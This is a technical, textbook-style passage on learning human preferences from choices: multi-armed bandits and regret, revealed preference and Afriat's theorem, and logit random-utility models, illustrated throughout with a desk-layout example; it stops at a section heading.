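# Learning Human Preferences from Choices: Revealed Preference, Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Assistive Bandit

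## Choices, preferences and the bandit problem

Preference learning means inferring what people want from what they do. Economists work from purchases, and computer scientists from clicks, film ratings or the way someone steers a robot. Both estimate a number for how much the person values each option, which economists call utility and computer scientists call reward. Most methods in both fields assume that the person already knows these values and acts on them, with occasional mistakes.

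People's choices often don't reflect settled preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes someone trying out different ways to organise a desk while a personal robot watches and tries to help. If the robot treats every choice as a considered one, it will assume the most frequent layout is the favourite, and may well be wrong. If it allows for the experimenting, it has a better chance of working out what the person wants. It can also suggest a layout the person would never have tried alone, such as one that is better for their back.

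Suppose a desk can stand by the window, against the wall or in the middle of the room, and that each day spent at it is either good or bad. By the window 80% of days are good, against the wall 60%, and in the middle 30%. The person wants the window but doesn't know it yet, because they can learn these percentages only by sitting in each place. Say they try each layout for one day, the sun happens to glare on the window day, and the day against the wall goes well. They move the desk to the wall and leave it there. An observer who sees where the desk stands, but never how the day went, concludes that the person prefers the wall. Neither of them has done anything foolish, but the observer is wrong because the person's choice reflects what they learned in three days of trials, which isn't enough to show that the window is better.

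### Preference orderings and utility

A person's preference ordering ranks the options. It is complete if the person can compare any two of them (indifference counts as an answer), and transitive if someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. When both conditions hold and there are finitely many options, we can give each option a number so that preferred options always get larger numbers. This assignment is called a utility function.

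Ordinal utility uses only the order of the numbers. Giving the window, the wall and the middle of the room the values 3, 2 and 1 describes the same ranking as giving them 10, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the size of the differences, and those differences matter when the person chooses between gambles. Suppose they can have the wall for certain, or a coin flip between the window and the middle of the room. With the values 3, 2 and 1, the flip is worth 2 on average, the same as the wall, so they are indifferent. With 10, 2 and 1, the flip is worth 5.5 on average, so they take it. Only the zero point and the unit of a cardinal utility are arbitrary. For example, multiplying 3, 2 and 1 by five and adding seven makes the flip and the wall both worth 17, so the person is still indifferent.

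A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chose when other options were available. It may show a helper that the person prefers the window to the wall, but not how much worse a day against the wall is. The models below average rewards over many rounds and compare the averages, so they need cardinal preferences, which also measure how much better one option is than another.

### The multi-armed bandit

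The problem of the person at the desk is known in mathematics as a multi-armed bandit. A player faces $K$ options, or arms, and in each of $T$ rounds pulls one arm and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, which the player does not know at the start. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, say the name comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms. They considered clinical trials a worthier setting, with several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long sequence of patients. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, lists many modern uses, including choosing news headlines, setting prices and recommending films.

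In round $t$, the player pulls arm $a_t$ and receives reward $r_t$. The history before round $t$ is the list $a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}$, and a strategy is a rule that turns any history into a choice of the next arm, or into probabilities over the arms. The player sees only the reward of the arm they pulled, so someone who sits against the wall on Tuesday never finds out how sitting by the window would have gone that day.

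The usual measure of a strategy is its regret, the reward it loses in expectation by not always pulling the best arm. Let $\mu_k$ be the average reward of arm $k$, $\mu^*$ the highest of these averages, and $N_k(T)$ the number of times the player pulls arm $k$ in $T$ rounds. Then

$$R(T) = \sum_{k} (\mu^* - \mu_k)\, \mathbb{E}[N_k(T)].$$

Each pull of an arm adds to regret the gap between that arm's average and the best arm's average. If a good day counts as 1 and a bad day as 0, the three layouts average 0.8 by the window, 0.6 against the wall and 0.3 in the middle. A person who in 100 days spends 70 by the window, 20 against the wall and 10 in the middle has a regret of 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 9. Spending all 100 days by the window would bring 80 good days on average, and this mixture brings 56 + 12 + 3 = 71, which is 9 fewer. The person cannot calculate this regret because they do not know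 the averages.

### Exploration and the cost of not knowing

A player exploits by pulling the arm that looks best so far, and explores by pulling another arm for the information it may provide. A player who only exploits follows the greedy strategy of trying each arm once and then always pulling the one with the highest average reward to date.

The person who left the desk against the wall was playing greedy. The first window day is bad with probability 0.2, and at least one of the other two layouts has a good first day with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. Both happen with probability 0.144. The window then has an average of zero, while some other layout has an average that can shrink but never reach zero, so the person never goes back to the window. From then on, the person loses at least 0.2 good days per day on average. Averaged over all cases, greedy loses at least 0.144 × 0.2 ≈ 0.029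 good days per day, for ever. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with ordinary statistical learning, where the naive approach of fitting the available data as well as possible is already close to optimal. That approach fails in a bandit because the player's choices determine which data arrive.

A strategy is consistent if its regret per round, $R(T)/T$, goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the arms are like. Greedy is therefore inconsistent. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) gave a simple consistent strategy for two arms. It pulls the first arm on every round in one sparse list fixed in advance, the second arm on every round in another such list, and whichever arm has the higher average on all remaining rounds. For example, the first list could be rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the second could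 be rounds 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. The forced pulls never stop, so both averages converge to their true values, but they take up only 199 of the first 10,000 rounds and a shrinking share after that.

Consistency is a weak demand, since regret may still grow without limit so long as it grows more slowly than $T$. How slowly can it grow? Lai and Robbins answered this for strategies whose regret, on every possible set of arms, grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$. (Some such condition is necessary. "Always sit by the window" has zero regret in the example, and would be a disaster in a room where the window is the worst place.) For these strategies they proved that

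$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{R(T)}{\ln T} \;\geq\; \sum_{k:\, \mu_k < \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_k}{I_k},$$

where $I_k$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm $k$ and those of the best arm, a measure of how quickly observations from arm $k$ show that it is not the best. For rewards of 0 or 1 with averages $p$ (arm $k$) and $q$ (the best arm), $I_k = p \ln(p/q) + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$.

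The proof uses a hypothetical second world in which inferior arm $k$ is slightly better than the best arm and everything else is the same. A strategy that does well in every world must pull arm $k$ nearly all the time in this one. The player can tell the two worlds apart only by pulling arm $k$, and each pull yields about $I_k$ units of evidence. If the strategy pulled arm $k$ far fewer than $\ln T / I_k$ times in the real world, the player would have too little evidence to rule out the hypothetical one, and the strategy would pull arm $k$ too rarely there as well.

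For the three layouts, $I$ is about 0.105 for the wall and 0.583 for the middle of the room, and the right-hand side is about 2.77. Over 10,000 days, the formula gives about 88 days with the desk against the wall and about 16 with it in the middle, for a regret of 25.5. Over a million days, the regret rises only to 38. The desk spends more days against the wall than in the middle because the wall is harder to tell from the window. The formula describes long-run behavior and is a poor guide to short games. At 50 rounds, the length of Chan and colleagues' experiments, it gives a regret of 10.8, only slightly less than the 11.7 from placing the desk at random.

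Regret grows logarithmically because the player lacks information about the arms, and the right prior knowledge removes this growth. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) describes a strategy for players who know in advance the average reward of the best arm and a lower bound on the smallest gap, but not which arm is which. The strategy's regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. Knowing only the lower bound on the gap is not enough to achieve this.

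### Strategies

A few strategies recur in research on people who are learning, sometimes as advice to a player and sometimes as models of how people behave.

Epsilon-greedy is the crudest fix for the greedy strategy. It pulls a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average. With ε fixed at 0.1, the person at the desk loses about 0.023 good days per day to random pulls indefinitely, so the strategy is inconsistent even though it eventually identifies the window as the best arm. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) showed in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to one over the round number, but the player has to set the rate using a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up.

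Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) strategies give each arm an optimistic score and pull the arm with the highest. In UCB1, the score after $n$ rounds is the arm's average reward plus $\sqrt{2 \ln n / n_k}$, where $n_k$ is the number of times that arm has been pulled, so a neglected arm's score slowly rises until the player tries it again. Auer and colleagues proved a logarithmic upper bound on UCB1's regret that holds at every finite time and requires no prior knowledge of the gaps. The bound is loose, allowing a regret of about 519 over 10,000 days for the three layouts, about twenty times the figure from the lower bound.

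Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average, draws one value at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the evidence so far.

The Gittins index applies when rewards are discounted by a constant factor each round. It scores each arm from that arm's own record, including the value of what further pulls might reveal. If the game is also endless, pulling the arm with the highest index each round is the optimal Bayesian strategy.

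Win-stay-lose-shift depends only on the last round. It repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches to another after a 0. Robbins worked out its long-run average for two coins that pay a dollar for heads. With chances of heads of 0.8 and 0.6, it earns about 73 cents a toss, against 70 for choosing at random and 80 for always tossing the better coin. In the worst case, with chances of 0 and about 0.586, it earns 17.2 cents a toss less than the better coin would. The rule keeps returning to the worse coin, so it is inconsistent. But Berry proved in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* that the win-stay half of the rule is sound for two arms whose success rates are independent under the player's prior beliefs: if an arm was the right one to pull and it pays off, it is right to pull it again.

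### The chooser who already knows

All these strategies are for a player who sees the rewards. An observer who sees only the pulls must make an assumption to infer values from choices. The usual assumption is that the chooser is noisily optimal, meaning that they pick the truly best option most often and their errors do not depend on experience. Chan and colleagues model this as a person who knows the average reward of every arm, picks the best arm with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random.

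With ε at 0.1, such a person puts the desk by the window on about 93% of days, as often in the first week as in the last. Each day's choice is independent evidence, so an observer who counts long enough will get the answer right. If the person doesn't already know what they like, counting can fail however long it goes on. A greedy learner who had one bad day by the window may keep the desk against the wall for the next thousand days. The observer learns nothing more about the window from those thousand choices, because they all follow from what happened in the first three days.

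## Recovering a utility function from consistent choices

Suppose instead that the person knows what they like and always chooses it. Since 1938, economists have studied how much of such a person's utility function an observer can recover from their choices. They have mostly looked at shoppers, because every change in prices or income gives a shopper a new set of options. An observer learns less from the desk, because all three layouts are available every day. A person who likes the window best puts the desk there every day, so the observer never learns which of the other two they prefer.

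### From the weak axiom to the generalized axiom

Paul Samuelson wanted to base the theory of demand on purchases alone, since nobody could measure the utilities that economists used to explain them. In his 1938 proposal, someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. They satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference if they never reveal the opposite preference.

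If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both of the following purchases. A buyer spends all their money on apples and pears, sold by the kilo. In the first week apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the buyer takes 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears, written (2,4), for a total of 10. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes (4,1) for 9. In the first week (4,1) would have cost only 6, leaving 4 for more fruit, so the buyer revealed a strict preference for (2,4). In the second week (2,4) would have cost only 8, leaving 1 for more fruit, so they revealed a strict preference for (4,1).

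Checking purchases two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a buyer has 2 to spend each week. In week one apples cost 2 a kilo, pears 1 and plums 3, and the buyer takes a kilo of apples. In week two the prices are 3, 2 and 1, and they take a kilo of pears. In week three the prices are 1, 3 and 2, and they take a kilo of plums. These choices reveal a preference for apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples. Yet no two of the purchases conflict, because each week the third fruit was too expensive. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) excludes cycles of any length. With only two goods, checking pairs is enough, according to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024).

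The strong axiom leaves no room for indifference. A buyer who takes (2,4) one week and (4,3) the next, at the same prices of 1 and 2, spends 10 both times and violates the axiom, though they may like the two bundles equally. The generalized axiom (GARP), which Hal Varian named in 1982, allows such ties. Under GARP, a cycle of revealed preferences is a violation only if at least one of the rejected bundles in it was strictly cheaper than the bundle the buyer took.

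### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every good satisfies GARP. If they violated it, utility would fall at least once around the cycle and never rise, so the first bundle would have less utility than itself, which is impossible. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits every purchase on it.

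Write $x^t$ for the bundle bought in week $t$, $p^t$ for that week's prices, and $p^t \cdot x$ for the cost of bundle $x$ at those prices. Afriat showed that GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of weeks $s$ and $t$,

$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle bought in week $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer that week. From these numbers we can write down a utility function directly:

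$$U(x) = \min_t \left\{ u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right\}.$$

Any bundle the buyer could afford in week $t$ costs no more than $x^t$, so the expression for week $t$ is at most $u^t$, and so is the minimum over all weeks. The inequalities ensure that $x^t$ has utility exactly $u^t$. So no bundle the buyer could afford that week has higher utility than the one they chose.

The hard part is showing that the numbers exist. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a short argument for lists without exact ties in cost. There must be at least one week in which every other bundle on the list was too expensive. Otherwise we could step from each bundle to another that was affordable when the buyer chose the first, and we would eventually return to a bundle already visited, completing a cycle. We can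 then set that week aside, find numbers for the rest, and bring it back with a utility low enough and a $\lambda$ high enough to satisfy the inequalities that involve it. A computer can check GARP in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of purchases.

For an example that passes, keep the first week and let the buyer spend only 7 in the second, on (3,1). Now (2,4), at 8, is out of reach, and the conflict has gone. Afriat's inequalities reduce to

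$$5\lambda^1 \leq u^1 - u^2 \leq \lambda^2.$$

Setting $u^2 = 0$, $u^1 = 5$, $\lambda^1 = 1$ and $\lambda^2 = 5$ gives a utility for $a$ kilos of apples and $b$ of pears of

$$U(a,b) = \min\{a + 2b - 5,\; 5(2a + b - 7)\}.$$

But the gap between the two bundles could just as well be 100. With $u^1 = \lambda^2 = 100$ and the other numbers unchanged, the function becomes

$$V(a,b) = \min\{a + 2b + 90,\; 100(2a + b - 7)\},$$

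and it fits the purchases equally well. Purchases without risk therefore can't supply the cardinal utility that the bandit models need.

The purchases don't fully determine even the buyer's ordering of the bundles. $U$ assigns 0 to (3,1) and −1 to (4,0), while $V$ assigns them 0 and 94, so the two functions rank these bundles in opposite ways. More purchases would narrow the possibilities, but any finite list leaves some comparisons open. A finite list also cannot show whether the buyer's true utility function is concave, because whenever some increasing function fits the purchases, a concave one fits too.

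The theorem applies to goods that the buyer can take in any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues show that it can fail when goods come only in whole units. In their example, a buyer takes one unit of the first good at prices (3,2) and one unit of the second at prices (2,3). The buyer takes the more expensive good both times, which violates GARP, but someone who likes the two goods equally and has no use for the leftover money could choose this way. The problem does not arise if the buyer can spend the leftover money on something divisible.

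### How serious is a violation?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real shoppers often fail it. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed a measure of how badly they fail. It uses a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and counts a preference as revealed only if the rejected bundle would have cost at most a share $e$ of what the buyer spent. Lowering $e$ first discards the comparisons in which the two bundles are closest in cost. Afriat's efficiency index is the highest value of $e$ below which no violation remains.

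In the first example, the rejected bundle would have cost 6 of the 10 spent in the first week and 8 of the 9 spent in the second. Both comparisons count as long as $e$ is at least 8/9. Just below 8/9, the second comparison no longer counts and the conflict disappears, so the index is 8/9, or about 0.89. (The conflict remains at exactly 8/9, so the index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ that remove it, but is not one of them.) If the buyer prefers (2,4), then in the second week they spent 9 on a worse bundle when (2,4) cost 8, and wasted a ninth of their spending.

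Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, applied the index to 38 long-term patients at a state hospital on Long Island. The patients worked for tokens and spent them on cigarettes, milk, clothes and admission to dances. Over seven weeks, experimenters halved and doubled the prices of groups of these goods. Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP. The other nine had indices from 0.81 to 0.99, and only one was lower than our fruit buyer's. Varian traced the violations to 14 inefficient purchases out of 266 (he prints the total as 256, but 38 patients over seven weeks make 266). He concluded that the patients came very close to maximising utility.

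How impressive this is depends on how a careless buyer would have scored. If only income changes and prices stay the same, every smaller budget fits inside every larger one, and a buyer who spends all their money can't fail the test. A buyer who picks a random point on each of the two budget lines in the fruit example fails only about 11% of the time. Small price changes also keep the index high. If the prices are 1 and 1.1 one week and 1.1 and 1 the next, with the same amount to spend, nobody can score below 0.91. The hospital's prices varied by a factor of four, which makes a high score harder to get by chance, but Varian doesn't compare the patients with buyers who choose at random.

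### Predicting the next purchase

A function that fits past purchases needn't predict the next one. Krishnamurthy recommends a cautious prediction that includes every purchase that would leave the whole list consistent with GARP. Suppose the buyer who took (2,4) and then (3,1) now faces a price of 1 for both fruits and has 6 to spend. Taking more than 2 kilos of apples would conflict with the first week's purchase, and taking 1 kilo or less would conflict with the second week's. So the prediction is between 1 and 2 kilos of apples, with the rest of the money spent on pears, which is quite precise for two observations. If the buyer had 20 to spend, though, every division of the money would be consistent, so the observer couldn't predict anything about the purchase.

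In *Learning from Revealed Preference*, Beigman and Vohra (2006) were the first to treat predicting a buyer's choices from past purchases as a statistical learning problem. In their setting, each occasion's prices and budget are drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the observer has to predict purchases on new occasions from the same distribution. If the observer assumes only that the buyer's utility is increasing and concave, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions for every distribution. Past purchases constrain the next one too little because this class of functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension, which roughly means that, for any number n, there are n occasions on which functions in the class could produce every possible pattern of high and low values.

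Beigman and Vohra also found a restriction that makes learning possible. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, describe it as a limit on jumps. *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015) describes it as Lipschitz continuity, meaning that a small change in the bundle can change its value only by a proportionally small amount. Either way, the observer can't confirm from the purchases that the buyer meets the restriction, and has to assume it.

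Zadimoghaddam and Roth assume much more and can say how many observed purchases are enough. In their main case utility is linear: each kilo of a good is worth a fixed amount, whatever else is in the bundle. The supply of each good is limited. The buyer starts with the good that gives the most value per unit of money, buys all of it they can, and moves on to the next. Each purchase therefore sets a bound on the ratio between two goods' values. If apples cost twice as much as pears and the buyer still takes apples first, a kilo of apples is worth at least two kilos of pears. If the buyer takes pears first when apples cost four times as much, a kilo of apples is worth at most four kilos of pears. The observer can then predict which fruit the buyer will take first at any price ratio outside the range from 2 to 4.

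The algorithm keeps such bounds for every pair of goods. With $d$ goods and a target error of $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $d^2 \ln(d^2/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ purchases. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, it then predicts correctly on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of new occasions. Zadimoghaddam and Roth extend the method to utilities in which each further kilo of a good is worth less than the one before, provided that this value doesn't fall too sharply. For these utilities, they require the predicted bundles to be only approximately correct. They also show that the number of purchases must grow at least in proportion to $d$, which left a gap between this lower bound and the algorithm's growth of roughly $d^2$.

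Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, closed the gap for linear utility. A buyer with linear utility takes the affordable bundle with the highest weighted sum of quantities. A linear classifier picks a label in the same way, so they could use a support vector machine, a standard method that chooses the weights so that each purchased bundle beats its closest rival by as wide a margin as possible. The number of purchases needed is then at most of order

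$$\frac{d \ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of ending up with a bad rule, and no method can do much better. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't give actual numbers of purchases, but the growth is informative. At 5% for both error and failure, going from 10 goods to 100 multiplies the older bound by about 160 and the newer one by about 9.

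The table compares the assumptions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column is for an observer who can set prices and budgets and wants to find the utility function exactly, when each of the function's parameters can be written in at most $n$ bits.

| Assumed utility | Purchases needed to predict | Purchases needed if the observer sets the prices |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing, concave function | No finite number is enough | |
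| Linear | $d/\varepsilon$ | $nd$ |
| A separate value for each good, falling in up to $\kappa$ steps | $\kappa d/\varepsilon$, if the observer knows the lengths of the steps | $n\kappa d$ |
| Constant elasticity of substitution (goods replace one another to a fixed degree) | $d/\varepsilon$, if the observer knows the degree | A constant number |
| Leontief (the buyer wants goods in fixed proportions) | A constant number | A constant number |

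The Leontief buyer is the easiest to learn about because every purchase shows the proportions in which the buyer wants the goods. Balcan and colleagues' approach also works for a buyer who sometimes deviates from the utility function. If the best linear utility function predicts all but a share $\eta$ of purchases, the observer can learn a rule that is wrong on at most $\eta + \varepsilon$ of them. The approach requires no assumption about the form of the deviations, whereas random utility models describe how the errors arise.

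All these guarantees cover new occasions drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. If apples never cost between two and four times as much as pears, the observer can predict perfectly without learning where in that range the buyer would switch. A shop that only forecasts sales doesn't need to know the switching point, but a helper that suggests something unfamiliar may need that information.

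### Testing whether a machine maximises anything

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour over time, and most of its methods assume that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's theorem to test that assumption first. His main example is a radar that adjusts itself while tracking a drone. The drone's operators change how it manoeuvres, and these changes act as prices. The radar's response, which is how precisely it measures each part of the drone's motion, acts as the bundle, and its limited resources act as the budget. If the record of manoeuvres and responses satisfies GARP, some utility function fits the radar's behaviour, and the operators can use it to predict what the radar will do next.

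He estimates a set of utility functions and argues that a single best estimate isn't useful, because the utility is only ordinal. An analyst who needs one function can take a point near the middle of the set of solutions to Afriat's inequalities, but this is a convention, and nothing in the data supports that point over the others. The operators can also choose manoeuvres that make the test more demanding, which someone who only watches can't do. But a radar whose designers expect the test can give up a little performance so that its responses only just satisfy the inequalities, which makes its real utility function hard to find.

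The operators must also know the radar's budget constraint. An observer who is wrong about which options the chooser had will draw the wrong conclusion from the choice. Krishnamurthy derives the constraint from the physics of tracking, but there is usually no such derivation for a person in a shop or at a desk.

### Preferences and beliefs

An observer who knows the options may still not know what the chooser believes about them. Suppose the person at the desk wrongly believes that the window lets in a cold draught, and so puts the desk against the wall every day. Their choices are consistent, and an observer would conclude that they prefer the wall, though they would move to the window if they knew the truth. No consistency test can detect this error, because the choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, and the observer sees only the choices.

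The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known criticism of revealed preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that we find the axioms plausible only because we already think of choosers as having preferences and reasons, so choices can't replace preferences and reasons as the foundation of the theory. One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If they stay silent because they think confessing is wrong, an observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that each cared about the other's sentence, which may not be true.

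Twenty years later, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen gave a case that depends on beliefs. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay away. If the acquaintance offers you tea or cocaine, you stay away. Adding an option you don't want has reversed your choice between the other two, which looks inconsistent. But you have learned something about your host from the offer, and tea with them now seems a different prospect.

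Some economists reply that the two teas are different options, and that the inconsistency disappears once the observer describes them properly. That is right, but the observer then needs to know what the chooser believes in order to list the options, and the theory was supposed to work without that knowledge. If any difference can make two options distinct, no two choices ever conflict, so no choices could fail the test. Changing tastes raise a similar problem. Murray Rothbard objected that being consistent at one moment doesn't commit anyone to the same tastes later. The fruit buyer may have stopped liking pears between the two weeks, and people who are still finding out what they like can also reverse their choices.

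Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* by limiting its aims. They argued that a utility function summarizes choices and helps explain and predict other choices, and that economists needn't claim it describes anyone's motives or wellbeing. This answers Sen as far as forecasting is concerned, but it is little use to a helper, who wants to know whether the person would be better off by the window.

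A more constructive reply is to estimate beliefs and preferences together. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how choices among bets can separate them. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on sunshine, for the same prize, thinks rain is more likely. Once the observer knows the person's probabilities, choices between bets with different prizes reveal how much each prize is worth to them. Dziewulski and colleagues point to a test of this kind by Echenique and Saito, for an observer who isn't told the probabilities. The separation works only if a prize is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs, so the prize couldn't be an umbrella, which is worth more in the rain. The observer also has to see the person choose among suitable bets, which ordinary shopping rarely offers.

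## Choices made with error: random utility and learning from comparisons

People often choose differently when offered the same options twice. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and repeated some of the questions later without warning them. Over three repetitions, 90% of the subjects changed at least one answer. When the repetitions came in a row, and the subjects knew they would, 71% still did. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave 155 people the same 47 pairs of gambles four times each. Any two answers to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time, as we would expect if people picked their favourite in each pair about 89% of the time. The gambles' outcomes stayed hidden until the end, so people did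 not change their answers because they had learned which gambles paid well.

Random utility models use as evidence the reversals that a consistency test like GARP counts as violations, because how often someone picks an option is a clue to how much they prefer it. If a person picks the window over the wall on 55% of days, and the window over the middle of the room on 95%, they probably like the wall more than the middle.

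### The logit formula

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first model of this kind in 1927. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random error that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Thurstone used normally distributed errors, which give a simple formula for the choice probabilities with two options but no convenient one with three or more. With more than four options, the calculation was still impractical in the 1970s, according to McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976).

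Duncan Luce began from the choice probabilities instead. In 1959 he assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. We can then pick any option as a reference and let $v_i$ be the odds of choosing option $i$ over it. The probability of choosing $i$ from a set is $v_i$ divided by the sum of the $v$'s of all the options in that set.

The economist Daniel McFadden connected the two approaches in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. In a random utility model, option $i$ has utility $U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $V_i$ is fixed and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error. McFadden showed that Luce's formula follows if the errors are independent and each has the standard extreme-value distribution, for which the probability that $\varepsilon_i$ is at most $y$ is $\exp(-e^{-y})$. The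 density of this distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

The quickest derivation, which Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, sets out, reduces the choice to a contest between option $i$ and its best rival. The best rival's utility $U^*$ is at most $y$ only if every rival's is, so we multiply the probabilities:

$$\Pr(U^* \leq y) = \prod_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(y - V_j)}\right) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-y} \sum_{j \neq i} e^{V_j}\right).$$

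This is the same distribution again, shifted by $V^* = \ln \sum_{j \neq i} e^{V_j}$. However many rivals there are, the best of them behaves like a single option with fixed utility $V^*$. To find the probability that option $i$ wins, take each possible value $u$ of $U_i$, multiply its density by the probability that $U^*$ is below $u$, and add up. With the substitution $z = e^{-u}$, the sum becomes

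$$P_i = \int_0^\infty e^{V_i} e^{-z e^{V_i}} e^{-z e^{V^*}} dz = \frac{e^{V_i}}{e^{V_i} + e^{V^*}} = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

This is the logit formula. McFadden also proved that if the errors are independent and share one distribution, only the extreme-value distribution leads to this formula.

To let the errors be larger or smaller, we multiply every utility by a scale $\mu$, so that $P_i$ is proportional to $e^{\mu V_i}$. The standard deviation of the errors is then about $1.28/\mu$. Take the three desk layouts, with the average share of good days as the utility: 0.8 by the window, 0.6 against the wall and 0.3 in the middle of the room. Let $\mu$ be 5, so the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.26. Then

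$$e^{4} \approx 54.6, \qquad e^{3} \approx 20.1, \qquad e^{1.5} \approx 4.5,$$

which add up to 79.2, and the person chooses the window on 69% of days, the wall on 25% and the middle on 6%. With $\mu$ at 20 the window's share would be 98%, and with $\mu$ at zero each layout would get a third.

In Chan and colleagues' simpler model, with a random pick on 10% of days, the wall and the middle would each be chosen on about 3% of days. An observer could learn which layout is best but nothing more about the other two. A logit chooser makes large mistakes less often than small ones, so an observer can learn from the mistakes too.

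### What the frequencies identify

An observer who knows the formula can use the shares to compare differences in utility, because the logarithm of the ratio between two shares equals $\mu$ times the difference in utility. This logarithm is 1 for the window and the wall, and 1.5 for the wall and the middle. The observer can conclude that the second gap is one and a half times the first, which is correct, since the gaps are 0.2 and 0.3.

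Adding 100 to all three utilities leaves the shares unchanged, so the observer can't tell from them whether any of the layouts is good. Doubling the utilities and halving $\mu$ doesn't change the shares either. As Bierlaire explains, the data identify only the product of the scale $\mu$ and the utilities, so analysts usually set $\mu$ to 1, which amounts to measuring utility in units of error.

This matters when comparing two people. Suppose two colleagues share a room, and one chooses the window 98% of the time and the other 69%. The first may care four times as much about where the desk goes, or may care equally and make smaller errors. Both explanations fit their choices equally well, so a helper can't use the choices to decide whose preference should count for more.

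The scale cancels when we compare two parts of the same person's utility. In his lecture on *Nested logit*, Bierlaire fits a logit model to 2,544 choices among flight itineraries, with coefficients for fare, legroom and arrival time. Dividing the legroom coefficients by the effect of the fare gives an extra inch of legroom on a non-stop flight a value of about $5 for a man and $9 for a woman, each earning $100,000 a year.

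Choice frequencies can therefore provide a cardinal utility, which error-free purchases could not. But that utility depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. Suppose people choose A over C 99% of the time and B over C 99.9% of the time. B's utility advantage over C is then 1.50 times A's with extreme-value errors, but 1.33 times A's with Thurstone's normal errors. The two distributions give nearly the same results when choices are less lopsided.

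The repeated-choice experiments give a more serious reason for doubt. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people almost never varied their answers when one lottery was clearly better, as a logit model predicts. Among the harder questions, however, the difference in expected utility was a poor predictor of how often people varied their answers. Most of those who gave different answers when the same question was repeated in a row said they had done it on purpose, often to hedge, and 29% of all subjects paid a small fee at least once to have a coin decide for them. An analyst who fits a logit model to the choices of someone who is hedging will conclude that the person is nearly indifferent, when they may want some of each. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that a random utility model could still fit their data if people's utilities can change between a question and its immediate repeat.

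Spicer and colleagues found that answers became more consistent over the four rounds but no closer to the gambles' expected values. Subjects relied increasingly on simple rules instead. A logit model fitted to each round would show shrinking errors, but the experiment does not support treating the later choices as a truer record of what the gambles were worth to these people.

Variation in choices can come from within each person or from differences between people. McFadden remarks that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to an experimenter who draws a new person for every choice, each with a fixed utility function. If an office records that 69% of desks are by the window, everyone there may waver between wanting the window and not, or 69% of people may always want it and the rest never. A furniture supplier forecasting demand can ignore this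 difference, but a helper moving one person's desk can't.

### Red buses and blue buses

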